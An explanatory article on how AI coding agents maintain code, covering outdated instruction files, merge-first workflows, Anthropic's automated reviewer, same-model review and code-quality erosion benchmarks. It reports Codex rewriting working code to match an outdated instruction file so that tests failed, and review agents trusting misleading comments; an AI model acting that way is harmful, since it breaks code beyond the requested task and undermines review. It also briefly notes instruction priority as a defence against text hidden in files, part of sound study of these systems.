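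Xu and Wu's own experiment shows that a single outdated line in an instruction file can do a lot of harm. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the working code used another, such as printing messages to the screen instead of writing them to a log. Then they asked two agents to add a feature. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

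Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive information. Agents receive the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to prioritize instructions so that text hidden in a file can't take control of them. Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation, and to report the conflict, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and all tests then passed.

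The fix suits the experiment, where the file was always out of date, but in Ghimire and Damian's sample the code was often what needed to change. One project told agents not to import a user-interface library it was removing, while 132 imports remained. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions might well keep using the library because the existing code does. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating whether a rule describes the present or a goal, and listing the current exceptions. The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's doc-gardening agent. It corrects documents to match the code, while an ordinary coding agent may change the code to match the documents, so the outcome could depend on which agent acts first.

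Xu and Wu found this problem in OpenAI's public Codex repository, a different codebase from Lopopolo's. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file there contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

It is much less clear whether accurate instruction files improve the code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested real ones with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on tasks from real repositories. The files could change what the agents did, but they never turned a near miss into a success. The study covered at most 17 tasks, with three repeats, and measured success on single tasks. An instruction to use the shared helper functions may not help with the current task but may still save work a year later. Finding out whether instructions about quality slow the decay of a codebase would take a different kind of experiment.

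### The case for merging first

Lopopolo sums up the team's approach to merging as "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The reasoning is that the team can get more changes from agents by paying for more computing, but its engineers' attention is fixed. If every pull request needs a person's approval, the queue of finished work keeps growing.

Waiting in a queue also makes a change more likely to conflict with others that reach the main code first, or to need testing again. Any task that builds on it has to wait too. For the same reason, the team cut its build time to under a minute. When a newer model did not wait as long for slow builds, the engineers spent a week switching from one build system to another until they reached that speed.

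If an agent can write and merge a correction in minutes, it makes little sense to hold up fourteen changes a day to catch the one that is wrong. The team treats unreliable tests similarly. A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. When one fails, the team often reruns it or repairs it later instead of blocking the merge for long. The risk is that some real faults also appear only now and then, and those look exactly like flaky tests.

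Lopopolo adds that this approach would be irresponsible where throughput is low. If a team merges two changes a day and a repair takes up a developer's afternoon, half an hour of review is well worth the time. The team gave up mandatory human approval, but its agents still wait for tests, linters and one another's reviews before merging.

A rough formula shows what the argument depends on. Let $W$ be the cost of holding a change for human review, $p$ the probability that the review would find a fault, $C$ the extra cost of correcting that fault after the merge, $h$ the harm it does per day and $T$ the number of days until somebody notices. Merging first is cheaper on average if

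$$p\,(C + hT) < W$$

If a review takes 20 minutes and finds a fault in one change out of twenty, merging first saves time as long as the average fault causes less than 400 minutes, or about seven hours, of extra work. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has published none. Most small bugs cause less work than that, but the average also includes rare disasters. If one change in a thousand causes 1,000 hours of extra work that a review would have prevented, the expected loss is an hour per change, three times as long as the review takes.

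So errors have to be found quickly, because $h$ accumulates over $T$ days and $C$ rises as other changes come to depend on the fault. They also have to be reversible, because otherwise no amount of agent labour can reduce $C$, and they must do little harm in the meantime.

OpenAI's team meets the last requirement best. Its users are mostly colleagues, and Lopopolo agreed in the interview that the team isn't building infrastructure that must almost never fail. Since a person approves each release, a bad merge can stay in the main code for a while without reaching users. Merging first would be much harder to defend for a payment system or a hospital's records.

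Whether an error can be reversed depends on what it affects. An agent can rewrite a bad function, but it can't take back a leaked password or recover customer data that a faulty program has overwritten. Even code gets harder to undo at this pace. At 14 merges per working day, a fault found after a week has about 70 newer changes on top of it.

How soon an error is found depends on its kind. The missing time limit set off an alert, linters catch forbidden dependencies before the merge, and the cleanup agents look for bad patterns daily. But the shop that charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros would set off no alarm, and only a customer who knows the rule could notice the mistake. The program runs fast, the logs look normal, and the layers are in order.

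### What the team's account leaves out

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, noticed this gap within a week of OpenAI's post. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), a note on Martin Fowler's website, she observes that all the measures concern the code's internal quality and maintainability, and that "verification of functionality and behaviour" is missing. She also points out that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

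Codex does operate the application and record its fixes on video, and people try out each release, so her criticism is slightly too strong if it means that nobody checks behaviour. But a video shows only that one scenario worked once, as judged by the agent that wrote the fix. Lopopolo doesn't explain how the team would find out if change 900 had silently broken something from change 200. He also doesn't report the rates of defects, reverts or repeated repairs, which would show whether mistakes really are easy to correct.

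Böckeler returned to the subject in a longer article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), where she calls behaviour "the elephant in the room". She writes that most people who give their agents a lot of freedom rely on a specification, an AI-written test suite and some manual testing, and she thinks AI-written tests are not good enough yet. The fault-enforcing tests that Charoosaei and colleagues measured support her view.

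The article also restates an old rule of software teams, that the earlier a problem is found, the easier it is to fix. According to ZenML's summary, Lopopolo's team often found the opposite, that it took less work to adjust a sentence in the golden principles and let the next round of agents apply it than to add another check before the merge. Both can be right, because changing a sentence can easily correct a style that agents follow everywhere, while a wrong calculation that other code relies on gets harder to fix over time.

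Böckeler also doubts that the approach could be applied to older codebases. Adding strict rules to one might feel like running a code checker on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by warnings, and she remarks that "the harness is most needed where it is hardest to build". Lopopolo also warns that the results depend on this repository's structure and tools and may not carry over without similar investment.

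Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how the coherence of the architecture will change over years when agents write all the code. Their experience covers only five months, which is short for software, but he told Latent Space that he has very often lost track of what the code looks like. Once, a colleague replaced the component through which Codex operated the application, and Lopopolo kept using it without knowing that anything had changed. The engineers meet for 45 minutes every day, largely to keep each other up to date.

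Replacing the component was arguably a success, since the new one worked so well that nobody had to care. But if the agents met a problem they couldn't solve, the engineers would have to understand a system they hadn't written and mostly hadn't read. They would rely mainly on the design documents and decision logs, so the accuracy of those documents matters to people as much as to agents.

The pace has kept rising, by the team's own count. Lopopolo reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day at the end of 2025 and five to ten a day in January, after a new model came out. By June, according to Tessl, each engineer averaged 70 a week, up from 3.5 a week. That starting point can't be right, because at 3.5 a week the original 1,500 pull requests would have taken about twenty engineers. If Lopopolo meant 3.5 a day, the increase is fourfold rather than twentyfold. At the June rate, seven engineers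 would merge 98 changes per working day, and ten minutes of human review for each would take about sixteen hours.

The same team built Symphony, a system that assigns tasks from an issue tracker to many Codex agents. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, say it came out of the no-hand-written-code project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* reports OpenAI's claim that some of its teams merged 500 percent more pull requests in their first three weeks with the system. When a person does look at one of Symphony's pull requests and rejects it, the system deletes the work and an agent starts again. Correcting a change this way takes little effort, but it's possible only before the merge, while nothing else depends on the change.

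## Anthropic's automated reviewer and what it misses

At Anthropic, which develops Claude, agents write most of the code and other agents review nearly every change, but a person still decides what to merge. This process is more automated than GitHub's default, where people do the reviewing, but less automated than that of the OpenAI team whose agents merge their own work. Unlike that team, Anthropic has published some figures on what its automated reviewer finds.

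Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. Before Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

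Anthropic measured both figures itself, and both are based on lines of code. The 80 percent figure covers only code merged for production use, and Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 percent or more if scripts and experiments are included. Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. An agent that copies a function into three files merges more lines than one that reuses it. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output over working without AI, but Anthropic expects the true gain was lower. For review, though, the number of lines matters more than their usefulness because somebody has to read them all, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

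### From pull request to ranked findings

Anthropic released its reviewer as a product, Code Review, in March 2026. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. The system then checks every suspected bug against what the code does to filter out false alarms. It removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

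Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change to a production service. The change looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem on their own.

Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, lists three labels for findings: important, nit (a minor issue) and pre-existing (a bug that was in the codebase before the pull request). The pre-existing label matters for continuous maintenance because it gives the team another chance to find a fault that an earlier change left behind. For instance, while examining a change to encryption code in the storage software TrueNAS, the reviewer found an older bug nearby that kept wiping stored encryption keys.

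By default, Code Review looks for bugs that would break the program in production and doesn't report missing tests. A missing test does no harm on the day of the merge, but without it the team may not notice when change 60 breaks what change 10 added. Teams can add a rule that every new feature needs a test.

Code Review never approves a pull request and by default never blocks one. A review doesn't hold up the merge if it crashes, times out, or is skipped because the organisation has reached its monthly spending limit. Teams that want to block merges can write their own check that reads the number of important findings and stops the merge if there are any.

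An average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, which can be far more than the change itself cost. At that price, reviewing the tests from GitHub's $80 trial, with one pull request a day for 45 days, would have cost $675 to $1,125.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16 percent to 54 percent since the company began using its automated reviewer. The reviewer finds issues in 31 percent of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines and in 84 percent of those with more than 1,000, at an average of 7.5 issues each for the larger group. Engineers mark less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect.

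That last figure is hard to interpret. In the product, each comment has optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If Anthropic's engineers mark findings the same way, ignoring a doubtful comment leaves no record, so the true share of false alarms could be well above 1 percent.

An outside test suggests the same, although developers of a competing tool ran it. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared review agents on pull requests with a list of known issues. When Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, it found 13 percent of the listed issues, and 16 percent of its comments matched one. With Opus 4.6 or a Qwen model, it found 23 to 29 percent of the issues, but only 7 to 8 percent of its comments matched. The test counts a correct comment as a false alarm if the problem isn't on the list, so these figures probably understate the reviewer's performance. Anthropic's figure probably makes the reviewer look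 better than it is.

Even a reviewer whose comments are nearly all correct may miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 174 past pull requests from Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. Of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78 percent were useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the defects. The best agents in the test, which ran models older than today's, found about a third. Anthropic tunes its reviewer using engineers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but engineers can rate only the comments it posted, so the ratings contain no information about the bugs it missed.

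### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic has published one figure on missed bugs. It used the automated reviewer to re-examine the causes of past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and concluded that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached production.

Those bugs had already got past the engineers who wrote them and whatever reviews and tests the changes went through, and had done enough damage to count as incidents. Catching a third of them is a real gain over the checks Anthropic had at the time. But the reviewer wouldn't necessarily catch a third of all bugs, because the sample leaves out those that people or tests stopped before the merge and those that nobody has noticed yet.

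Anthropic doesn't say how many bugs it examined, which model did the reviewing or what the other two thirds had in common. One incident it has described in detail suggests some reasons for the misses. Claude Code keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. In March 2026, engineers merged a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared reasoning again at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

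According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this change passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by employees. The fault arose where three parts of the system met, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

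Engineers then ran Code Review again on the pull requests responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when they gave it the other repositories it needed for context, while Opus 4.6 did not. So a newer model with more context can catch some bugs that earlier reviews missed, and Anthropic has since been adding support for extra repositories.

A reviewer that looks for coding errors cannot catch other kinds of failure. During the same weeks, Anthropic also made Claude Code worse by lowering its default amount of reasoning and by instructing the model to keep its replies short. Both changes worked as intended. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3 percent drop in performance. A reviewer could miss the web shop's faulty delivery rule in a similar way if nobody had written down the correct one.

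Catching a known bug in hindsight is also easier than catching a new one. In the test with Opus 4.7, the engineers knew which pull requests to examine, which repositories would help, and what the right answer looked like. A vague remark about the faulty line can count as a catch afterwards, but before the merge an engineer would have had to decide whether it was worth investigating. A test on known bugs also doesn't count the false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes, and those distract engineers from correct warnings.

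The result is also hard to apply to Anthropic's present codebase, because it measures how well Claude finds errors made by people, and Claude now writes most of the code. Favaro and Clark present the bugs as mistakes by some of the world's best engineers that Claude can now catch.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, independent researchers Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They gave review agents the code as it stood at the time, without saying that it contained a bug, and counted a success if one of the agent's five highest-ranked findings described the bug. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge. Opus 4.6, released about half a year earlier, found 36.4 percent, close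 to Anthropic's third. The match may be a coincidence, since the two samples contain different kinds of bugs. But if Anthropic repeated its analysis with a current model, the share would probably be higher.

Open-source projects may be easier for the agents, however. On 800 further tasks from two very large company repositories, the agents' scores fell by up to 25.5 percent. In the open-source sample, 46 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23 percent in the company code. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely ran the code, and even Opus 5 did so in fewer than one step in ten.

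The agents also did worse on large pull requests and on those that fixed bugs. The odds of detecting a bug in a bug fix were about half those for a pull request that added a feature, other things being equal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break. This weakness matters for maintenance because much of the work is fixing bugs.

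Growth in output can also cancel out what a reviewer gains. Suppose that serious bugs increase in proportion to the lines merged, and that automated review removes a third of them. With eight times as many lines per engineer, the number that get through, relative to the earlier level, is

$$8 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 5.3$$

The proportionality is an assumption, and better code or a better reviewer would lower the result. The reviewer would have to catch seven of every eight such bugs to bring the number back to its earlier level through review alone.

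### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

The main objection to having Claude review Claude's code is that the reviewer may well make the same mistake as the author. For example, Claude might write code that relies on a library function returning an empty list when the function actually returns nothing. A human reviewer may catch the error, but a second copy of Claude could easily miss it. More reviewing agents wouldn't help if they all missed the same bugs.

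Agents struggle to judge finished work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked models to accept or reject implementations without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. Sun and colleagues' agents did better at judging their own code, but all of that code was vulnerable, so a reviewer that called everything vulnerable would have been right every time.

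Anthropic's product has an easier task than the models in Cuadron and Gupta's test, because it searches for specific bugs and doesn't have to declare a change correct. But a busy engineer may take "no issues detected" to mean that the change is correct. The 53 percent figure also doesn't show that blind spots are shared, because the models might be equally bad at judging anyone's code.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by the same model also had more findings in common than reviews by different models. This fits with shared blind spots, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so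 the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

The two models' misses weren't independent either, evidently because some errors are hard for both. In the runs Song compared, Claude found 56 of the errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 56.7 percent, but they would have found about 64 percent if their misses had been independent.

Song's study is small and has a single author, who could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found. More importantly, the objection is about mistakes a model makes because it treats something false as true, and planted errors differ from those.

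Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested code review on mistakes that models had made themselves. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and a reviewer then returned each solution unchanged or corrected, without running the code. The table gives the share of solutions that passed the hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
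|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it differed from the author. When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired three of its ten failed solutions and broke three correct ones. GPT-5.5 repaired many of its own mistakes, which suggests that Claude's result wasn't simply due to a blind spot shared by author and reviewer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it fixed three solutions and broke thirteen. A team that replaced Claude with a weaker reviewer just to get an independent opinion could end up with more bugs.

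Contest problems fit in a single file and come with a complete description, so they leave out most of what makes maintenance hard. Anthropic's reviewer also posts comments instead of rewriting the code, so a mistaken objection does no damage by itself, but it can if the agent that wrote the change accepts every comment, as OpenAI's agents did at first.

A model might also be too lenient with code that resembles its own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to choose between two solutions to a short programming task without saying who wrote them. Compared with a neutral judge, Claude Haiku favoured its own solutions over DeepSeek's by 11.8 percentage points. Much of this came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution included a description of what it did, Claude picked it 84 percent of the time. When the researchers put all the solutions into the same style, Claude's preference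 for its own disappeared.

This is reassuring about self-preference, but it is also a concern because agents can effortlessly write confident explanations for code that is wrong. Yang and colleagues found cases in which review agents trusted a misleading comment or pull request description. A reviewer that sees the code without its explanation might judge it more objectively, but would know less about what the change was meant to do.

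The coding agent and the reviewer may share instructions as well as a model. Claude Code reads a project's CLAUDE.md file when it writes code, and Code Review reads the same file when it checks that code. If an outdated file misleads the coding agent, as in Xu and Wu's experiment, the reviewer may treat the resulting code as correct because it follows the file's instructions. Code Review points out when a pull request makes a statement in the file outdated, but Anthropic doesn't describe a routine check for statements that were already wrong. Using another company's model for the review wouldn't solve this if that model read the same file.

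### Human reviewers miss bugs too

The alternative to an imperfect automated review is often a hurried human one. Anthropic's customers report that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read carefully, and 84 percent of Anthropic's own pull requests used to receive no substantive comment.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can completely replace human inspection. A person usually reads only the changed lines and gets tired, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history without tiring. The argument is strongest for bugs that a patient reader would find. It is weaker where review depends on the knowledge that Yang and colleagues' agents lacked in the company repositories, because employees may never have written that knowledge down.

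Yang and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of human and agent review. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs in the sample before the merge, and people found the rest only later. Opus 5 alone found 71.9 percent of the bugs, and human reviewers and Opus 5 together would have found 82.1 percent. The agents were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, while people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. A team that relied on agents alone could therefore catch more bugs but let more code debt through.

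The 82.1 percent figure depends on people reviewing just as carefully when they have an agent's findings in front of them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that casts doubt on this. Expert developers who received a model's review focused on the places it pointed to. They found more of the minor issues but not more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

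## Code quality when agents keep extending their own code

Code debt can build up through changes that each look harmless, such as a tenth special case added to the same function. To measure this buildup, researchers have to let an agent extend the same program several times and examine the code after each change.

Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his colleagues built SlopCodeBench to test agents on extending their own code. It has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. At each later checkpoint, it gets an extended specification and has to continue from the code it has already written. Every checkpoint is a fresh session, so only the files carry over.

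*SlopCode Bench*, a page by Snorkel AI, which supports the project, explains the benchmark's design. The specification fixes only the program's inputs and outputs, such as the commands and the output format. The agent decides how to divide the program into files and functions, because prescribing even a function name would make part of that decision for it. The agent sees a few examples but none of the tests. The problems have three to eight checkpoints each and include a password manager, a backup scheduler and a program that grades spreadsheets.

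### A search tool that outgrows its design

In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must search Python files for exact text, such as "TODO:", or for a regular expression (a text pattern such as "one or more digits"), and print the file, line and column of each match. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++.

The third checkpoint requires patterns that match the structure of the code. The pattern `print($X)` should find every call to `print` with one argument, and `$X == $X` should find places where the code compares something with itself. By the fifth and last checkpoint, the tool also has to rewrite the code it finds and support Rust, Java and Go.

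For the first two checkpoints, the tool can treat each file as a long string of characters. To handle `print($X)`, it needs a parser, a program that breaks code down into its grammatical parts. In `print(max(a, b))`, for example, the first closing bracket belongs to `max`, so a simple text search would cut the argument off too early.

How much work this takes depends on how the agent structured its code at the first checkpoint. If it kept finding matches separate from reading files and printing results, it can add a new way of finding matches without changing the rest. If it put everything into one function, the agent must either reorganise that function or squeeze a second kind of search into it.

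In one agent's program, for example, the function `find_matches_in_file` was 117 lines long by the fifth checkpoint. It checked whether a rule was an exact text, a regular expression or a structural pattern, collected the matches, and then checked the kind of rule again while going through them. Anyone who adds a fourth kind of rule has to find and change both checks.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced a more extreme case in a problem about managing computing resources from the command line. The program's `main` function started with 38 lines and used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, it had 240 lines, and Claude had replaced the library with its own loop. The loop contained two almost identical branches for each of seven options, one for values after a space (as in `--role admin`) and one for values after an equals sign (as in `--role=admin`). One short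 helper function could have handled all seven options.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski's team measures this kind of decline with two scores. *Structural erosion* is about complexity piling up in a few large functions. It builds on *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions the function makes. A function without any `if` or loop has a complexity of 1. The complexity mass of a function $f$ is

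$$m(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $CC$ is its cyclomatic complexity and $SLOC$ its number of source lines. Because of the square root, a function that is four times as long, at the same complexity, has only twice the mass. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{CC(f) > 10} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}$$

Suppose the web shop's order program has three functions:

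| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `calculate_total` | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| `read_order` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `print_receipt` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only `calculate_total` is above the threshold, so erosion is 160 / 200 = 0.8. If an agent split that function into three with a complexity of 6 each, erosion would fall to zero, although the three functions together would still make the same 15 decisions. Erosion would be zero whether the split made the code much easier to understand or just spread the same confusing logic across three functions.

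*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|F \cup D|}{L}$$

Here $F$ is the set of lines that match a list of wasteful patterns, $D$ is the set of duplicated lines, and $L$ is the total number of lines. A line in both sets counts once. In a program of 200 lines with 30 wasteful and 50 duplicated ones, of which 10 are both, verbosity is 70 / 200 = 0.35. Snorkel AI counts 205 rules for wasteful code. One flags `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. Some of these rules are matters of taste, and breaking one does little harm compared with copying a calculation into three places.

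### How the programs changed

Across 15 models, erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is natural because the programs had to do more at each checkpoint. But erosion and verbosity are shares, so they don't rise just because a program gets longer.

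Most of the added verbosity came from agents repeating code that was already there. Duplication grew by 96 percent, while the number of wasteful patterns per line hardly changed. The cost of each checkpoint also grew by a factor of 2.2. Part of this increase is expected because the agent has more code to read each time.

Orlanski and his colleagues then took the same measurements in 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, using up to 30 commits from each project's history. A step in this table is one checkpoint for the agents and one sampled commit for the repositories.

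| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |

People's code also gets more verbose, nearly as often as agents' code does, but the two differ more in how fast it happens. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the agents' average.

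The difference in speed is hard to interpret, though, because the agents' programs are small. One bad 100-line function changes the score a lot in a 500-line program but barely at all in a 500,000-line framework. A checkpoint is also a different amount of work from the interval between two sampled commits. The levels of erosion and verbosity are easier to compare, but even there the agents wrote small tools alone and from scratch, while most of the repositories had grown over years. A fairer comparison would give human programmers the same 36 problems and instructions, with no chance to ask questions.

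### Why the scores are so low

None of the 15 models solved any problem completely. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent) under the *strict* score, which counts a checkpoint only if the program passes that checkpoint's tests and those of all earlier checkpoints.

Under strict scoring, an early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint. The search tool's specification requires column numbers to start at 1. An agent that starts them at 0 and never notices fails all five checkpoints, however well it handles structural patterns and rewriting later on. The agent never sees the tests, so it has little chance of discovering the mistake.

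When only a checkpoint's own tests count, GPT-5.5's score rises to 28.1 percent, or 55 checkpoints. In 26 of these, the newly requested feature worked but something from an earlier checkpoint didn't. It isn't clear from the scores whether the agent had just broken the earlier work or had got it wrong at the start. When only each checkpoint's core tests count, the score is 66.8 percent, so GPT-5.5 usually built the main feature correctly but missed some detail.

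All of these scores are all-or-nothing for each checkpoint, so a program that passes 99 of 100 tests counts as a failure. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, ran four newer models on 35 of the problems and measured the share of hidden tests that the final program passed. They describe that share as close to saturation. Both results can be true, because an agent that gets nearly everything right may still make a small error at almost every checkpoint. For a tool used once, the share of tests passed is probably more useful. In continuous maintenance, the error stays in the code, which is the reason for a strict score.

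The effect gets stronger in longer series. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make sixty consecutive changes to an existing web application for a veterinary clinic, each adding or revising a business rule. Overall, the agent implemented the current rule correctly more than 99 percent of the time. But in the version built with Spring, a widely used Java framework, all the tests accumulated so far passed after only 26.7 percent of the last twelve changes. That figure is somewhat too low because two of the tests were under-determined. Even so, a team that checked each change only against its own request would have seen almost no failures.

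### Newer models

By November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard included several models released after the original evaluation. The table compares some of them with GPT-5.5. "Effort" is the setting for how much the model reasons, and the cost is per checkpoint.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
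| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

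The best strict score has risen from 29 checkpoints to 32, a surprisingly small gain for models far ahead of GPT-5.5 on many other tests. Anthropic's models have improved more, but they started lower, with Opus 4.7 passing only 8.2 percent.

Perhaps agents are no better than this at getting every detail right over several steps. But such different models all scoring between 13 and 16 percent may also mean that some tests require things the specifications leave open. Under strict scoring, one such test at the first checkpoint would make the whole problem impossible to solve. The published scores don't settle which explanation is right, so someone would have to check the failed tests one by one.

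The measures of code quality have changed more. At its highest listed effort, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16, slightly below the average of the human repositories, but its erosion is still well above theirs. More effort lowered verbosity and erosion for both Astra and Opus 5.5, at about three to four times the price. The strict score rose by three checkpoints for Astra and fell by three for Opus, differences small enough that they could easily be chance.

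The leaderboard doesn't show which instructions the agents received. Its lowest erosion score, 0.28 for GPT-5.4, matches a run in which Orlanski's team explicitly asked for clean code, so comparing it with the newer models' scores may be misleading.

### Asking for cleaner code

In the main experiment, Orlanski's team told the agent that it only needed to implement the specification fully, so an agent that paid no attention to the next change was following its instructions. To find out how much this mattered, the team wrote another prompt asking for good structure, with related functions grouped into files and no function that does everything. They also listed habits to avoid, such as deep nesting, long chains of conditions and unnecessary error handling.

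| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Verbosity, plain | Verbosity, quality | Strict, plain | Strict, quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

Erosion fell by a third to more than half, and GPT-5.5's programs ended up less eroded than the average human repository. A different prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding, helped less.

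With either prompt, the programs started out cleaner but in most cases got worse about as quickly as they did without it. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code was better at the end than at the beginning when it had the quality prompt. If the usual pattern held over a longer series, code written with the prompt would eventually become just as bad, only later.

The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. From the second checkpoint on, it included an instruction to concentrate on adding the new features. An agent that follows this will write its new functions carefully and leave the old ones unchanged, including those that no longer suit the program. So we can't tell from the experiment what would happen if the agent were instructed to reorganise existing code first whenever a new feature didn't fit.

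The way companies train models may be part of the problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving model-written code, describes two kinds of training that can reward length. When models were trained on human preferences, researchers found that much of the improvement in the models' scores came from longer responses. A common method for training on tasks with checkable answers is also biased towards longer responses, especially when the responses are incorrect. These biases could help explain the verbose code, but nobody has tested this directly.

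The quality prompt made the code cleaner but may also have made it less correct. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer checkpoints, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed the same number. The drop is weak evidence because, under strict scoring, a handful of early mistakes could account for all 11. GPT-5.4's score on each checkpoint's own tests rose from 23.5 to 25.5 percent with the prompt.

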